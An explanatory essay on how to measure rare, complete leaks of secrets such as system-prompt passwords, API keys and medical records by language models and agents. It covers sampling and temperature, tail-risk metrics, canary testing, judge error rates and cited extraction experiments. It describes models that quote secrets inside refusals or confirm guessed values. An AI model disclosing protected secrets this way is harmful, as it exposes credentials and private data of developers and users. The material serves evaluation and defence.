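# Rare full disclosure of secrets by language models that are safe on average

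## What the problem is and the terms needed to measure it

Rare full disclosure occurs when a language model that almost always protects private information discloses an entire secret in an occasional reply. Suppose a company puts a database password in its customer-service assistant's instructions, along with an order never to reveal it. The assistant refuses the first 99,999 requests for the password, then reveals it in the next reply. Its success rate is 99.999% by the usual scoring, but whoever received that last reply can now log in to the database.

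Secrets in a model's instructions are a realistic setting for studying disclosure. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its list of security risks. The entry lists API keys and database credentials among the secrets that a model's instructions may reveal. It advises developers to keep them out of the instructions, and warns that training a model not to reveal its instructions does not guarantee that it will comply. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the same setting as a test bed in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They gave a model a password with an order never to reveal it, and scored each incoming prompt by how probable it made the forbidden reply.

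A *secret* is a piece of information that the model can access or has learned and should withhold from the person or system it is answering. Whether something is a secret depends on the recipient, so a diagnosis is a secret from other patients but not from the patient's doctor. *Full disclosure* is an output from which a reader can copy or decode the whole secret, and *partial disclosure* is an output that states some of it. *Indirect leakage* is information that a reader can infer from outputs that never state the secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), for example, models wrote stories that avoided a secret word but revealed it through their themes.

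### Where secrets sit

When language models were only chatbots, the privacy worry was that they could memorise passages of their training text in their *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys privacy in *agents*, systems that act on a user's behalf, and describes a wider set of risks. Agents query databases, open files, search private document collections, call outside services, exchange messages with other agents and keep a memory from one session to the next. Any of these can bring a secret into the model's input. So can the developer's instructions (the *system prompt*) and the conversation itself. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that a model may repeat something a user said many turns earlier, even when it is irrelevant.

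A developer's options for protecting a secret depend on where it is. Instructions, memories, retrieved documents and tool results all reach the model as text, so a developer can leave out the sensitive part. Information learned in training is in the weights and can't be deleted like text. Researchers try to remove it by further training, called *unlearning*, and much of the evidence on rare disclosure comes from tests of whether unlearning worked.

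An agent's outputs also include more than its final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that an agent can expose data well before it composes an answer, through the queries it writes, the values it passes to a tool or the notes it saves to memory. A password sent in a web request is fully disclosed even if it never appears in the chat window.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. The software around the model selects one token, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

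Systems select each token in one of two broad ways. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same reply, apart from small technical variations. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so replies to the same prompt can differ. A setting called *temperature* controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model at some step assigns 0.999 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.001 to a token that begins the password. At temperature 1, the password token keeps its original chance of one in a thousand. A temperature of 0.5 reduces that to about one in a million, and a temperature of 2 raises it to about 3%. Many systems also use *top-p* sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of most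 probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p.

Greedy decoding would never select the password token at that step, since 0.001 is less than 0.999. A tester who uses it sees one reply and learns nothing about the others. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference on models that had supposedly unlearned a set of news articles. When asked for the new number of a Polish bus route, the unlearned models gave irrelevant or garbled greedy replies, but the worst of 64 sampled replies gave the number, 669. The example is weaker than it looks, because a comparison model retrained without the articles also produced 669 in its worst sample, and a three-digit number close to the old one (666) is not hard to guess by chance. The paper's broader finding comes from three standard test sets, on which nearly all the unlearning methods examined leaked more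 as more replies were drawn.

The same gap appears in safety training generally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording, to five models trained to refuse them. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The requests sought dangerous advice, not secrets, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often models leak passwords.

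### Which prompt arrives and which reply the model draws

Whether a model discloses a secret depends on which prompt someone happens to send and which reply the model happens to sample. The *leak probability* p(x) of a prompt x is the chance that one sampled reply to x discloses the secret in full. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity for unwanted behaviour of any kind and calls it the elicitation probability. The *average leak rate* is the leak probability averaged over all the prompts in a test or a deployment.

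Two models can have the same average leak rate even though their risk is spread very differently across prompts. Suppose an *even* model has a leak probability of 0.00005 on every prompt, while a *concentrated* model leaks half the time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Half of one in 10,000 is 0.00005, so the averages are equal. If a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random, the chance of including at least one of the concentrated model's dangerous prompts is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. More than nine times in ten, the tester would see only prompts that never leak, and sampling more replies to them would not reveal the risk.

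If the tester draws a single reply to each prompt, the two models are impossible to tell apart. Each reply has the same 0.00005 chance of being a disclosure, and either model has about a 4.9% chance of leaking somewhere in the test. The difference appears when prompts are repeated. A person who happens to find a dangerous prompt and sends it ten times to the concentrated model has a 99.9% chance of getting the secret. Ten attempts on the even model have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, whatever the prompt. The way a tester divides replies among prompts also matters. Drawing 1,000 replies to one randomly chosen prompt would detect a leak from the even model 4.9% of the time, but from the concentrated model only 0.01% of the time.

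The concentrated model differs from the even model in its *tail*, the rare prompts and rare replies with the most severe disclosure. One measure of the tail across prompts is *worst-prompt risk*, the highest leak probability among a given number of prompts. Among 100,000 random prompts, it is 0.00005 for the even model and almost certainly 0.5 for the concentrated one.

Chance can enter through both the choice of prompt and the sampling of the reply, and studies of rare failures often fix one to examine the other. Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate how often a bad reply follows. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, decode greedily, so that each prompt has exactly one reply and only the choice of prompt is random. Both approaches are legitimate, but a small estimate from one does not imply a small estimate from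 the other. Eshra and colleagues, who studied runaway and repetitive output rather than leaks, also stress that a tail depends jointly on the model, the measure of severity and the distribution of prompts. Their own estimates changed substantially when they changed the source of the prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use. A leak rate is similarly hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used to measure it.

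### The chance of at least one disclosure

Suppose each of n independent replies has the same probability p of disclosing the secret. One reply is clean with probability 1 − p, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.00001, the rate suggested by the password case, the numbers run as follows.

| Replies (n) | Expected disclosures (n × p) | Chance of at least one |
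|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The two right-hand columns nearly agree when n × p is small, so people often use n × p as a shortcut for the chance of at least one disclosure. The gap widens as n × p approaches 1. At 100,000 replies the expected number of disclosures is one, yet about 37% of such runs contain none, because others contain two or more. A model like this can pass a test because 99% of runs of 1,000 replies contain no disclosures, as the top row shows.

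When prompts differ in their leak probabilities, the clean probabilities still multiply, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ)). Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They find that it can be high even when no single prompt has a high leak probability, because small chances accumulate over many replies. Very rare prompts add a further difficulty. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. Whether a small test can forecast such cases is a separate and harder question.

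The independence assumption fails in real use because users copy prompts that have worked for others, and an agent that writes a secret into its memory may repeat it in later sessions.

The formula also applies to grading mistakes. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then drawing 10,000 replies per request would produce at least one false alarm for about 63% of requests. That is close to the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which limits how much false alarms can explain, unless the judge errs more often on one model's replies than on another's.

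### Mean, quantile and expected shortfall

So far, each reply has counted as either disclosing the secret or not. Many secrets can be partly disclosed, so it makes sense to give each reply a severity between 0 and 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses such a scale, where 0 means that nothing leaked and 1 means that everything did.

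Compare two more imaginary models. A *trickling* model reveals 1% of the secret in every reply. An *all-or-nothing* model reveals the entire secret in 1% of its replies and nothing in the others. The mean severity is 0.01 for both. For a password the difference is enormous: one character in a hundred is useless to a thief, at least if it is the same character every time. (If each reply revealed a different part, a hundred of them would be enough to assemble the whole.)

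A high *quantile*, the severity that a stated share of replies does not exceed, can miss rare full disclosures. The 95% quantile is 0.01 for the trickling model but 0 for the all-or-nothing model, because more than 95% of the all-or-nothing model's replies reveal nothing. The more dangerous model therefore gets the better score. Banks had the same problem with value at risk, a quantile of their losses that they long relied on. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, objected that it gives only the smallest loss within the worst cases and ignores how bad the rest are. They proposed using the average loss within the worst cases, which is called *expected shortfall*, conditional value at risk or CVaR.

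| Severity per reply | Trickling model | All-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 95% quantile | 0.01 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 0.01 | 1 |

Expected shortfall at the 99% level is the average severity of the worst 1% of replies by count. A common alternative averages every reply at or above the 99% quantile, but this gives badly wrong results on all-or-nothing scores. The all-or-nothing model scores 0 on exactly 99% of its replies and 1 on the rest, so its 99% quantile is 0. Every reply is at or above that quantile, so the alternative gives the ordinary mean, 0.01, instead of 1. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare the competing definitions and find that they agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps, as it always does when scores are 0 or 1.

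Expected shortfall can be computed over prompts as well as replies. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in language models, ranks models by their mean risk over the worst 5% of prompts. The mean leak probability over the worst 0.01% of prompts is 0.00005 for the even model described earlier and 0.5 for the concentrated one.

The percentage should be chosen more carefully than it usually is, because a large one can make rare disclosure look harmless. If each reply discloses everything or nothing, and a share p of them disclose, the expected shortfall over the worst share a is p/a, up to a maximum of 1. The password assistant, with p = 0.00001, has an expected shortfall of only 0.001 over its worst 1% of replies. The figure reaches 1 only when the worst share shrinks to one reply in 100,000, and a test of a million replies then leaves just ten to average.

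## How a model that usually refuses comes to reveal a whole secret

If a model leaks a password in one of every 100,000 replies, that reply will usually contain the whole password, not just a character or two, because each token depends on the tokens before it. A reply that has begun to state the secret will probably finish it.

### One unlikely token, then several likely ones

Suppose a password is eight tokens long. At the point where the assistant would normally begin a refusal, the password's first token has a probability of 0.001. If the model happens to draw it, the reply now contains the start of a string that appears in full in the system prompt, and continuing that string is much more probable than breaking off. Say that each of the seven remaining tokens then has a probability of 0.95. The probability of the whole password is

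0.001 × 0.95^7 ≈ 0.0007,

or about 7 replies in 10,000. Another 3 in 10,000 begin the password and go wrong somewhere, and the other 9,990 contain none of it. Greedy decoding still never shows the password.

A model could reach the same 7 in 10,000 chance of full disclosure by giving each of the eight tokens a probability of about 0.40. Then 40% of replies would contain the first token and 16% the first two, so a tester would notice within a handful of replies. Rare full disclosure is harder to spot because a single step accounts for nearly all of the improbability, leaving very few partial disclosures for a tester to notice.

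Lowering the temperature makes disclosures rarer but more often complete, because temperature changes the token probabilities at every step. Assume that at each later step the remaining 0.05 belongs to a single other token. At temperature 2, the chance of starting the password is about 3%, as before, but the probability of each later password token falls from 0.95 to 0.81. The full password then appears in about 7 replies in 1,000, and three quarters of the replies that begin it fail to complete it. At temperature 0.5, only one reply in a million begins the password, but 98% of those finish it.

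A top-p setting of 0.99 would remove the password token in this example, since the refusal token alone has a probability of 0.999. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. But the protection depends on the prompt. If another prompt lowers the refusal token's probability to 0.95 and raises the password token's to 0.05, a top-p of 0.99 keeps both. Without such a cut-off, as *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) points out, every token has a positive probability, so the probability of a leak can be extremely small but not zero.

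### What token probabilities show

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for this pattern in a model that had supposedly unlearned a set of BBC news articles. They sampled 500 replies to each question, picked out those that contained the correct answer, and computed the probability of each answer token given the text before it. In the example they print, the question is about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, and the answer is £45.50. After the pound sign, the 4 had an average probability of only 0.18. The averages for later tokens were much higher, at 0.64 and then 0.86.

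The results fit this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the averages come from only two replies that leaked the secret, and selecting leaked replies favours wordings that already made the answer likely. The pound sign doesn't reveal the secret, since almost any British price would start with it. The decisive token was the next one, the 4, where the model would have given a different amount more than 80% of the time. My invented figures of 0.001 and 0.95 would be too tidy for this case.

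Sampling can also turn a leak into a safe reply. In the same work, one unlearned model was asked 400 questions about invented authors. With greedy decoding, it gave the supposedly forgotten answer to 19% of them. With sampling, it gave the answer in only 62% of its replies to that 19%, but in 11% of its replies to the other questions. These changes nearly cancelled, so the average rose only from 19% to 20.5%.

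In these tests, models that didn't reveal the secret gave a wrong or garbled answer instead. The password test by Schwarzer and Niekum is closer to the case of a model that usually refuses, because their model was told to protect the secret. They based each prompt's score on the probability that the model reveals the password, so the score is informative even when no reply in a test leaks it.

Copying a credential also changes the model's probabilities in a way that software can detect. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that a model's uncertainty about the next token often drops as it starts to reproduce an API key or similar string from its context. Low uncertainty was one of the most heavily weighted signals in the paper's leak-detection classifier, although text that looked like a credential carried more weight. Because the unprotected system leaked in 71.2% of tasks, these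 results can show how copying proceeds once it has begun, but not how rarely a model that usually refuses starts copying.

None of these experiments recorded token-by-token probabilities for a model that leaks once in many thousand replies. The claim that such a model behaves like the eight-token example is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Refusals that quote the secret

A reply can be a refusal from start to finish and still disclose the secret. For example, an assistant for customs paperwork might write, "I can't tell you that the declared value is $48,000." In an early real case, Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote that its codename was Sydney and that it did not disclose this name to users.

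*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports how often models revealed a protected value in their final answer. In every adversarial trial, the value was already in the model's context, and instructions were the only safeguard against revealing it in that answer. Lee and Lee ran 20 tasks five times each on nine configurations, which differed in their models, tools and turn limits. Of the 895 trials they counted, 52 leaked the value in the final answer. In 27 of those, the model quoted the value while refusing the request, and in the other 25 it complied.

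The experiment shows that this happens, but not how common it is across models. Three of the nine configurations never leaked and a few accounted for most of the leaks, so the 27 may reflect the behavior of only one or two models. A rate of 52 in 895 (5.8%) is also far too high to call disclosure rare.

Whether the secret is revealed probably depends on wording chosen late in the reply, after the model has already decided to refuse. The model can either describe what it is withholding ("the declared value") or state it ("$48,000"). If that is right, training a model to refuse more often would not necessarily help, because these replies are already refusals. A test that counted refusals as successes would pass all 27 of them.

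### Requests to confirm a value

The password example needs eight draws because the model has to write the password out. If the question already contains the correct password, a single "yes" discloses all of it.

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) scripted conversations among agents in corporate, financial, healthcare and legal settings, and sorted the turns into eight kinds. One kind was a request to confirm, deny or restate a particular value, and agents disclosed the secret in 574 of 2,212 such turns (25.9%). For the other seven kinds, which included handing over a task, justifying a decision and making small talk, the rate was between 0.9% and 2.7%. Confirmation requests made up only 8% of all turns but 58% of all disclosures.

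Some of that gap may be less alarming than it looks, because the asker names a candidate value. The question itself may account for part of the 25.9%, and an agent that can name the right value may already know it. The model also ran at temperature 0, so whether it disclosed the secret depended on the prompt and not on random sampling. The 25.9% is therefore the share of scripted turns that led to a disclosure, not the chance of disclosure on each turn.

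Confirmation matters most for secrets with few possible values. Someone who knows that a patient has one of 20 conditions can ask about each in turn, and a model that denies the wrong ones but declines to discuss the right one reveals the answer. A long random password has too many possible values for this to work.

### Refusals that change from one run to the next

Small changes to a prompt could greatly change how often early GPT models revealed a secret. In an informal experiment with several versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the model played a character who knew a confidential password, and the experimenters drew 30 replies to each prompt at temperature 1. GPT-4 protected the password every time when another character asked for it indirectly. When a direct request and a refusal came before the indirect request, it protected the password in only 63% of replies. Changing the characters'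 names lowered that to 33%. The same change raised GPT-3.5's rate from 10% to 73%, and the experimenters could not explain why.

GPT-4 also revealed the password at temperature 0, even though 63% of its sampled replies to the same prompt protected it. This may be because a refusal can begin in several ways. Suppose two openings for a refusal have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.30, and the only opening for a disclosure has 0.37. At temperature 0 the model always discloses, because that opening is the most likely, although 63% of sampled replies refuse. A test at temperature 0 can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

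Newer models refuse direct requests much more reliably. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on four secret codes, with five direct requests per code, and the models refused all 160 requests. That is a small sample for detecting a rare event. A model with a 1.9% chance of leaking the code on each request would still refuse all 160 about 5% of the time. Even though the models refused, decoders (programs that infer the code from a model's outputs) still recovered information about it.

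There is far more data on refusals of harmful requests. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (A seed is the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws.) An automatic judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Averaged across the four models, the label changed between seeds for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.1% to 23.6%, but the rate for Gemma-3-12B rose only from 4.9% to 12.6%.

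Labels should not change at all at temperature 0, where nothing is random by design. Larsen attributes these flips to small differences in how graphics processors round numbers and to noise in the judge. At least 9 of the 81 flips for one model came from the judge alone. Full compliance did not increase with flipping. Its rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

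A refusal can depend on random sampling, so a single reply may misrepresent how a model handles a borderline request for a secret. The percentages do not apply to secrets, because they include shifts between refusal and partial compliance, and because a harmful answer can take many forms while a password is one exact string. Testing with five seeds also reveals only fairly common flips. If a prompt has a leak probability of 0.001, five replies would include a leak only 0.5% of the time.

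The copyright requests in Larsen's set are perhaps the closest to secrets, because they can involve reproducing particular text. They also drew by far the least consistent replies. For 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Larsen did not test secrets, but by the same reasoning, models might refuse less consistently to reveal a diagnosis, which some people may see, than a password that nobody should receive.

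### Secrets made of many facts

A password is a single string, but a medical record or a business plan contains many separate facts. Whether a model also reveals these all at once depends on how much each disclosure raises the chance of the next.

Suppose a model copies a record of ten facts as a block, with a 0.001 chance of stating the first fact and a 0.95 chance of continuing from each fact to the next. The whole record would then appear in about 6 replies in 10,000. If each fact instead had an independent 0.001 chance of appearing, about 1% of replies would disclose at least one fact, but the chance of all ten appearing in one reply would be 10^−30, which is effectively zero.

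Researchers do not appear to have tested directly which of these is closer to the truth. Even a two-part secret can split, however. When Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the full name of an invented author, Moshe Ben-David, the worst of 128 replies from one unlearned model was "Yossi Ben-David". The surname was right and the first name wrong. (The question mentioned that the author was born in Tel Aviv, where Ben-David would be a fair guess.)

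Ogundoyin and Ikram found that disclosure rates varied by type of information. In one arrangement of agents running on Gemini-3.7-Flash, the rates were 0% for dates of birth, account details and salaries, 3.7% for settlement amounts, 27.6% for confidential strategies and 63.6% for criminal histories. If rates differ similarly within a single record, the agents would often reveal the record's narrative parts but hardly ever its identifiers. The experiment didn't test this, because it tracked only one protected value in each scenario.

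Wording may explain part of the difference. A password has essentially one spelling, but a model can express a planned factory closure in hundreds of ways, and their probabilities add up. A low probability for any one sentence is therefore only weak evidence that the model won't reveal the fact. Until someone tests this directly, it is safer to assume that all-or-nothing disclosure applies to each fact separately, and to a whole record only when the model copies it verbatim.

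## Deciding what counts as a disclosure and how to score it

Before counting disclosures, a tester has to choose the secret, where to search for it, and which outputs count as revealing it. When real leaks are rare, a poor choice on any of these can inflate the measured leak rate tenfold or reduce it to zero.

### Planting canaries

A *canary* is an invented secret that a tester plants to detect disclosure. It puts no real data at risk and gives the tester an exact string to search for. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested a catalogue of 363 models, planting a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt with an instruction to protect it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to obtain the code. A model counted as leaking only if the exact code appeared in a reply, and 296 leaked it at least once.

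The code's length matters because a short code can appear in a reply by chance. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) used random four-digit numbers. Only 10,000 of those exist, so a reply that contains an unrelated four-digit number, such as a year, has about a 0.01% chance of matching the secret. Chance matches made no difference in the paper's tests, where attacks succeeded 15% to 22% of the time on average, but they would ruin a test of a model that leaks once in 10,000 replies. A random code of 16 letters and digits has about 5 × 10^28 possible values, so chance matches are not a concern.

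The drawback of a random code is that it doesn't resemble most of the data a model will have to protect. Serpa and colleagues acknowledge that their result is little guide to how models treat secrets with a meaning. The kind of secret can matter a lot. For *PrivDrift*, Maldonado Romero (2026) wrote conversations in which a user mentions an invented personal detail, and then asked the model for it some turns later. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the detail in 78% of replies when it was an email address and in none when it was a credit card number. Repeating the email address may even have been the right thing to do, since the user had supplied it. But a tester who planted only card numbers would have learned nothing about how the model handles email addresses. It is safest to plant both random codes, for exact counting, and invented records that look like the real data.

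A different canary in each document and each set of instructions shows where a leak came from. Canaries should also be new for each test. Serpa and colleagues used the same canary code for every model and printed it in their paper, so future models may be trained on it.

The prompt should not contain the canary. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* points out that a judge who sees only the output can't tell a disclosure from a repetition of something in the prompt. Serpa and colleagues' software removed the code from everything the attacking agent saw, so the agent could not have supplied it.

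### Searching the whole output

A refusal can quote the secret, so the search has to cover refusals as well as compliant replies. For an agent, it also has to cover tool calls, saved files, logs and messages to other agents. But not every appearance of the secret is a disclosure. In *SwarmLeak*, Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could look up a confidential record but were told not to post its contents in a group chat. They recorded look-ups separately and counted a disclosure only when the agent posted a protected value.

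A model may also change the secret's format. Maldonado Romero removed everything except digits from both the secret and the reply before comparing them, so a phone number matches whether it contains spaces or hyphens. With short secrets, this creates false matches because it joins unrelated digits, turning "13 files in 37 folders" into 1337. In a reply with 100 digits, a random four-digit secret would match by accident about 1% of the time.

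To detect encoded secrets, a tester needs a decoder for each encoding. The definition of a leak in *Checking Leakage Witnesses* can include any output from which a fixed, efficient program can recover the protected content, but it excludes anything that no such program recognises. A count of zero therefore means only that the decoders the tester ran found no leaks, so the tester should list those decoders with the result.

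Even a perfect search for the secret would miss a reply of "yes" that confirms a guessed password. Catching this requires a judge who sees the question as well as the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum used a probability score that needs no search, but it covers only the model's next token, so it misses leaks that begin later in the reply.

### Fragments and paraphrases

The number of guesses a thief would still need is a better measure of a password's remaining protection than the share of characters revealed. If a reply reveals 12 characters of a 16-character code, only about 15 million possibilities remain, and a computer can try them all quickly if nothing limits the number of attempts. If it reveals four characters, about 3 × 10^21 possibilities remain and the code is still safe. For other data, custom also affects what counts as a disclosure. Shops print the last four digits of a card on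 receipts, so few people would call those digits a leak.

Published leak rates often include replies that reveal only part of a secret. *PrivDrift*, for example, counts a reply as a leak if it reveals a substantial part of the secret, or enough to identify it. A study of full disclosure would need to separate partial leaks from full ones.

Paraphrases are harder to detect, because no string search can recognise every way of saying that a factory will close. Testers often give such replies to a second language model, along with the secret, and ask whether the reply reveals it. Ogundoyin and Ikram combined a judge model like this with string matching, using a three-step method from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026). A program first looks for the exact secret. It then looks for structured data such as card numbers, and counts them only if they pass a checksum, an arithmetic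 test that valid numbers satisfy. Text that has the right format but fails this test is flagged but not counted. The judge model assesses whatever remains. Ogundoyin and Ikram credit each disclosure to the first step that catches it, which shows how many disclosures only the judge model identified.

In *PrivDrift*, adding a judge raised the share of leaking conversations by at most 1.1 percentage points, from 53.5% to 54.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. But all the secrets were phone numbers, email addresses, social security numbers or card numbers, which string matching detects well. A judge would probably raise the share much more if the secrets were diagnoses or business plans.

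### When the judge errs more often than the model leaks

Suppose that 0.01% of a model's outputs disclose the secret. A judge flags all of them, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean outputs. In a million outputs, it flags 100 real disclosures and about 1,000 harmless replies, so only about 9% of its flags are real. Anyone who took the flags at face value would report a leak rate of 0.11%, which is 11 times too high. The same judge would be perfectly adequate for a model that leaks often:

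| True leak rate | Real disclosures per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The remedy is for a person to check all 1,100 flagged outputs, which is tedious but feasible, unlike reading a million. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms is a much weaker remedy, because if the judge's false-positive rate were 0.11% instead of 0.10%, there would be 100 extra false alarms, as many as there are real disclosures.

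Few tests are large enough to measure a judge's error rate so precisely. In *PrivDrift*, for example, the judge found no additional leaking conversations for GPT-OSS-120B, so it flagged none of the 1,569 replies in the 523 conversations where string matching had found no leak. But a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.19% would also flag none of them about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.001% with the same confidence would take about 300,000 clean replies with no false alarms. A tester can easily produce such replies by asking the judge about a canary that the model never saw, since every flag must then be false.

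An evaluator can estimate how often the judge misses disclosures by writing some by hand, in many different forms, and counting how many it catches. This is more efficient than reading a sample of unflagged replies, because so few of them contain a leak. Checking the flagged replies doesn't reveal any disclosures that the judge missed.

Exact matches to a long canary need almost no checking, so it makes sense to report them separately as a lower bound on disclosures. Serpa and colleagues go further and advise against relying on a model judge alone for any consequential decision.

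### Any disclosure or the average share

When a secret has several parts, a single test can produce very different scores. The records in *SwarmLeak* had five protected fields: a first name, a surname, a date of birth and two others that depended on the setting, such as a medical record number. Farajidizaji and colleagues report the share of runs in which the model disclosed at least one field, and also the average share of the five fields disclosed across all runs. These were the results with a single attacker:

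| Model | Runs with any disclosure | Average share disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 37.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Both of GLM 5.2's figures come from one field disclosed in one of 168 runs. Dividing the average share of the record disclosed by the share of runs with any disclosure gives the average share disclosed in those runs. This was 86% for Nemotron, 64% for GPT-OSS and 20% for GLM.

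Neither score measures how often a model disclosed the whole record. GPT-OSS disclosed something in 99 runs, and 317 fields in total, so it could have disclosed all five fields in as many as 54 runs or in none. A tester who cares about full disclosure has to count the complete records. The average also treats a first name as equal to a medical record number, and it might have been higher if the runs had not stopped at the first disclosure.

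The disclosure rate also depends on whether one counts replies or conversations. Maldonado Romero asked for each secret in three different ways. GPT-OSS-120B revealed the secret in 37.6% of all replies, and in at least one of the three replies in 47.7% of conversations.

### How an average in bits hides a full disclosure

Information theory measures the disclosure of any kind of secret in bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so revealing a random 128-bit key, which has 2^128 possible values, discloses 128 bits. Suppose an assistant refuses to reveal such a key in 9,999 of every 10,000 replies and states it in full in the other one. On average, it reveals 128/10,000 = 0.0128 bits per reply.

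As with the trickling and all-or-nothing models, a far safer assistant can have the same average. If 1.28% of its replies revealed one particular bit of the key, and it never revealed any other bit, a thief would still face 2^127 possible keys no matter how many replies they collected.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, address this by scoring each output separately. The leakage from an output y is

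log max over x of P(x | y) / P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the secret has the value x before anyone sees the output, and P(x | y) is the probability afterwards. The formula finds the value whose probability rose by the largest factor. If a refusal is equally likely whatever the key is, it changes no probabilities and leaks 0 bits. A reply that states the key raises its probability from 2^−128 to 1, and so leaks 128 bits (taking logarithms to base 2).

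Saeidian and colleagues motivate the measure with an example in which a secret has three equally likely values and two systems score the same on an older measure averaged over outputs. Every output of the first system leaks the same amount, but the second has an output that appears one time in six and identifies the secret with certainty. They argue that hiding this difference may be unacceptable in a field such as healthcare.

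They also define a guarantee that allows for rare failures by requiring leakage to stay at or below a limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The key-revealing assistant satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001, because only one in 10,000 of its replies leaks anything.

*Differential privacy*, the most widely used formal standard of privacy, has a similar δ. Applied to a single secret, its strict form requires that no output be more than e^ε times as probable under one value of the secret as under another. The assistant fails this for every ε, because a reply stating a particular key has probability 0.0001 if that is the real key and essentially zero if it isn't. The relaxed form lets the probability of any set of outputs exceed the e^ε limit by up to δ, so with δ = 0.0001 the assistant passes even at ε = 0.

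A small δ can therefore permit complete disclosure, because it limits how often the guarantee fails but not how badly. Expected shortfall corrects the same weakness in a quantile. δ also applies to each reply separately, so a δ of 0.0001 would allow about 100 disclosures of the key over a million replies.

Bits are also a poor measure of harm. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*, note that the probability of a secret's least likely value sets a ceiling on pointwise leakage. The ceiling is low for a secret with few possible values. If one patient in 20 has a particular diagnosis, stating it outright leaks only 4.3 bits, so a limit of 10 bits would permit the model to reveal it every time.

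### What averages are good for

Worst-case measures have drawbacks. Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes Security*, note that an attacker's average chance of success is easy to interpret, whereas the ε of differential privacy can't be reliably estimated from outputs alone, because testing can miss a violation whose probability is negligible. Strict protection also tends to make a system less useful. The strictest protection for an assistant would be to withhold the data from it entirely, but then it couldn't work with the data. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Škorić and Li (2019), in *Information-theoretic metrics for Local Differential Privacy protocols*, add that the worst case can be far from what a typical user experiences, and that strict differential privacy constrains even outputs that hardly ever occur.

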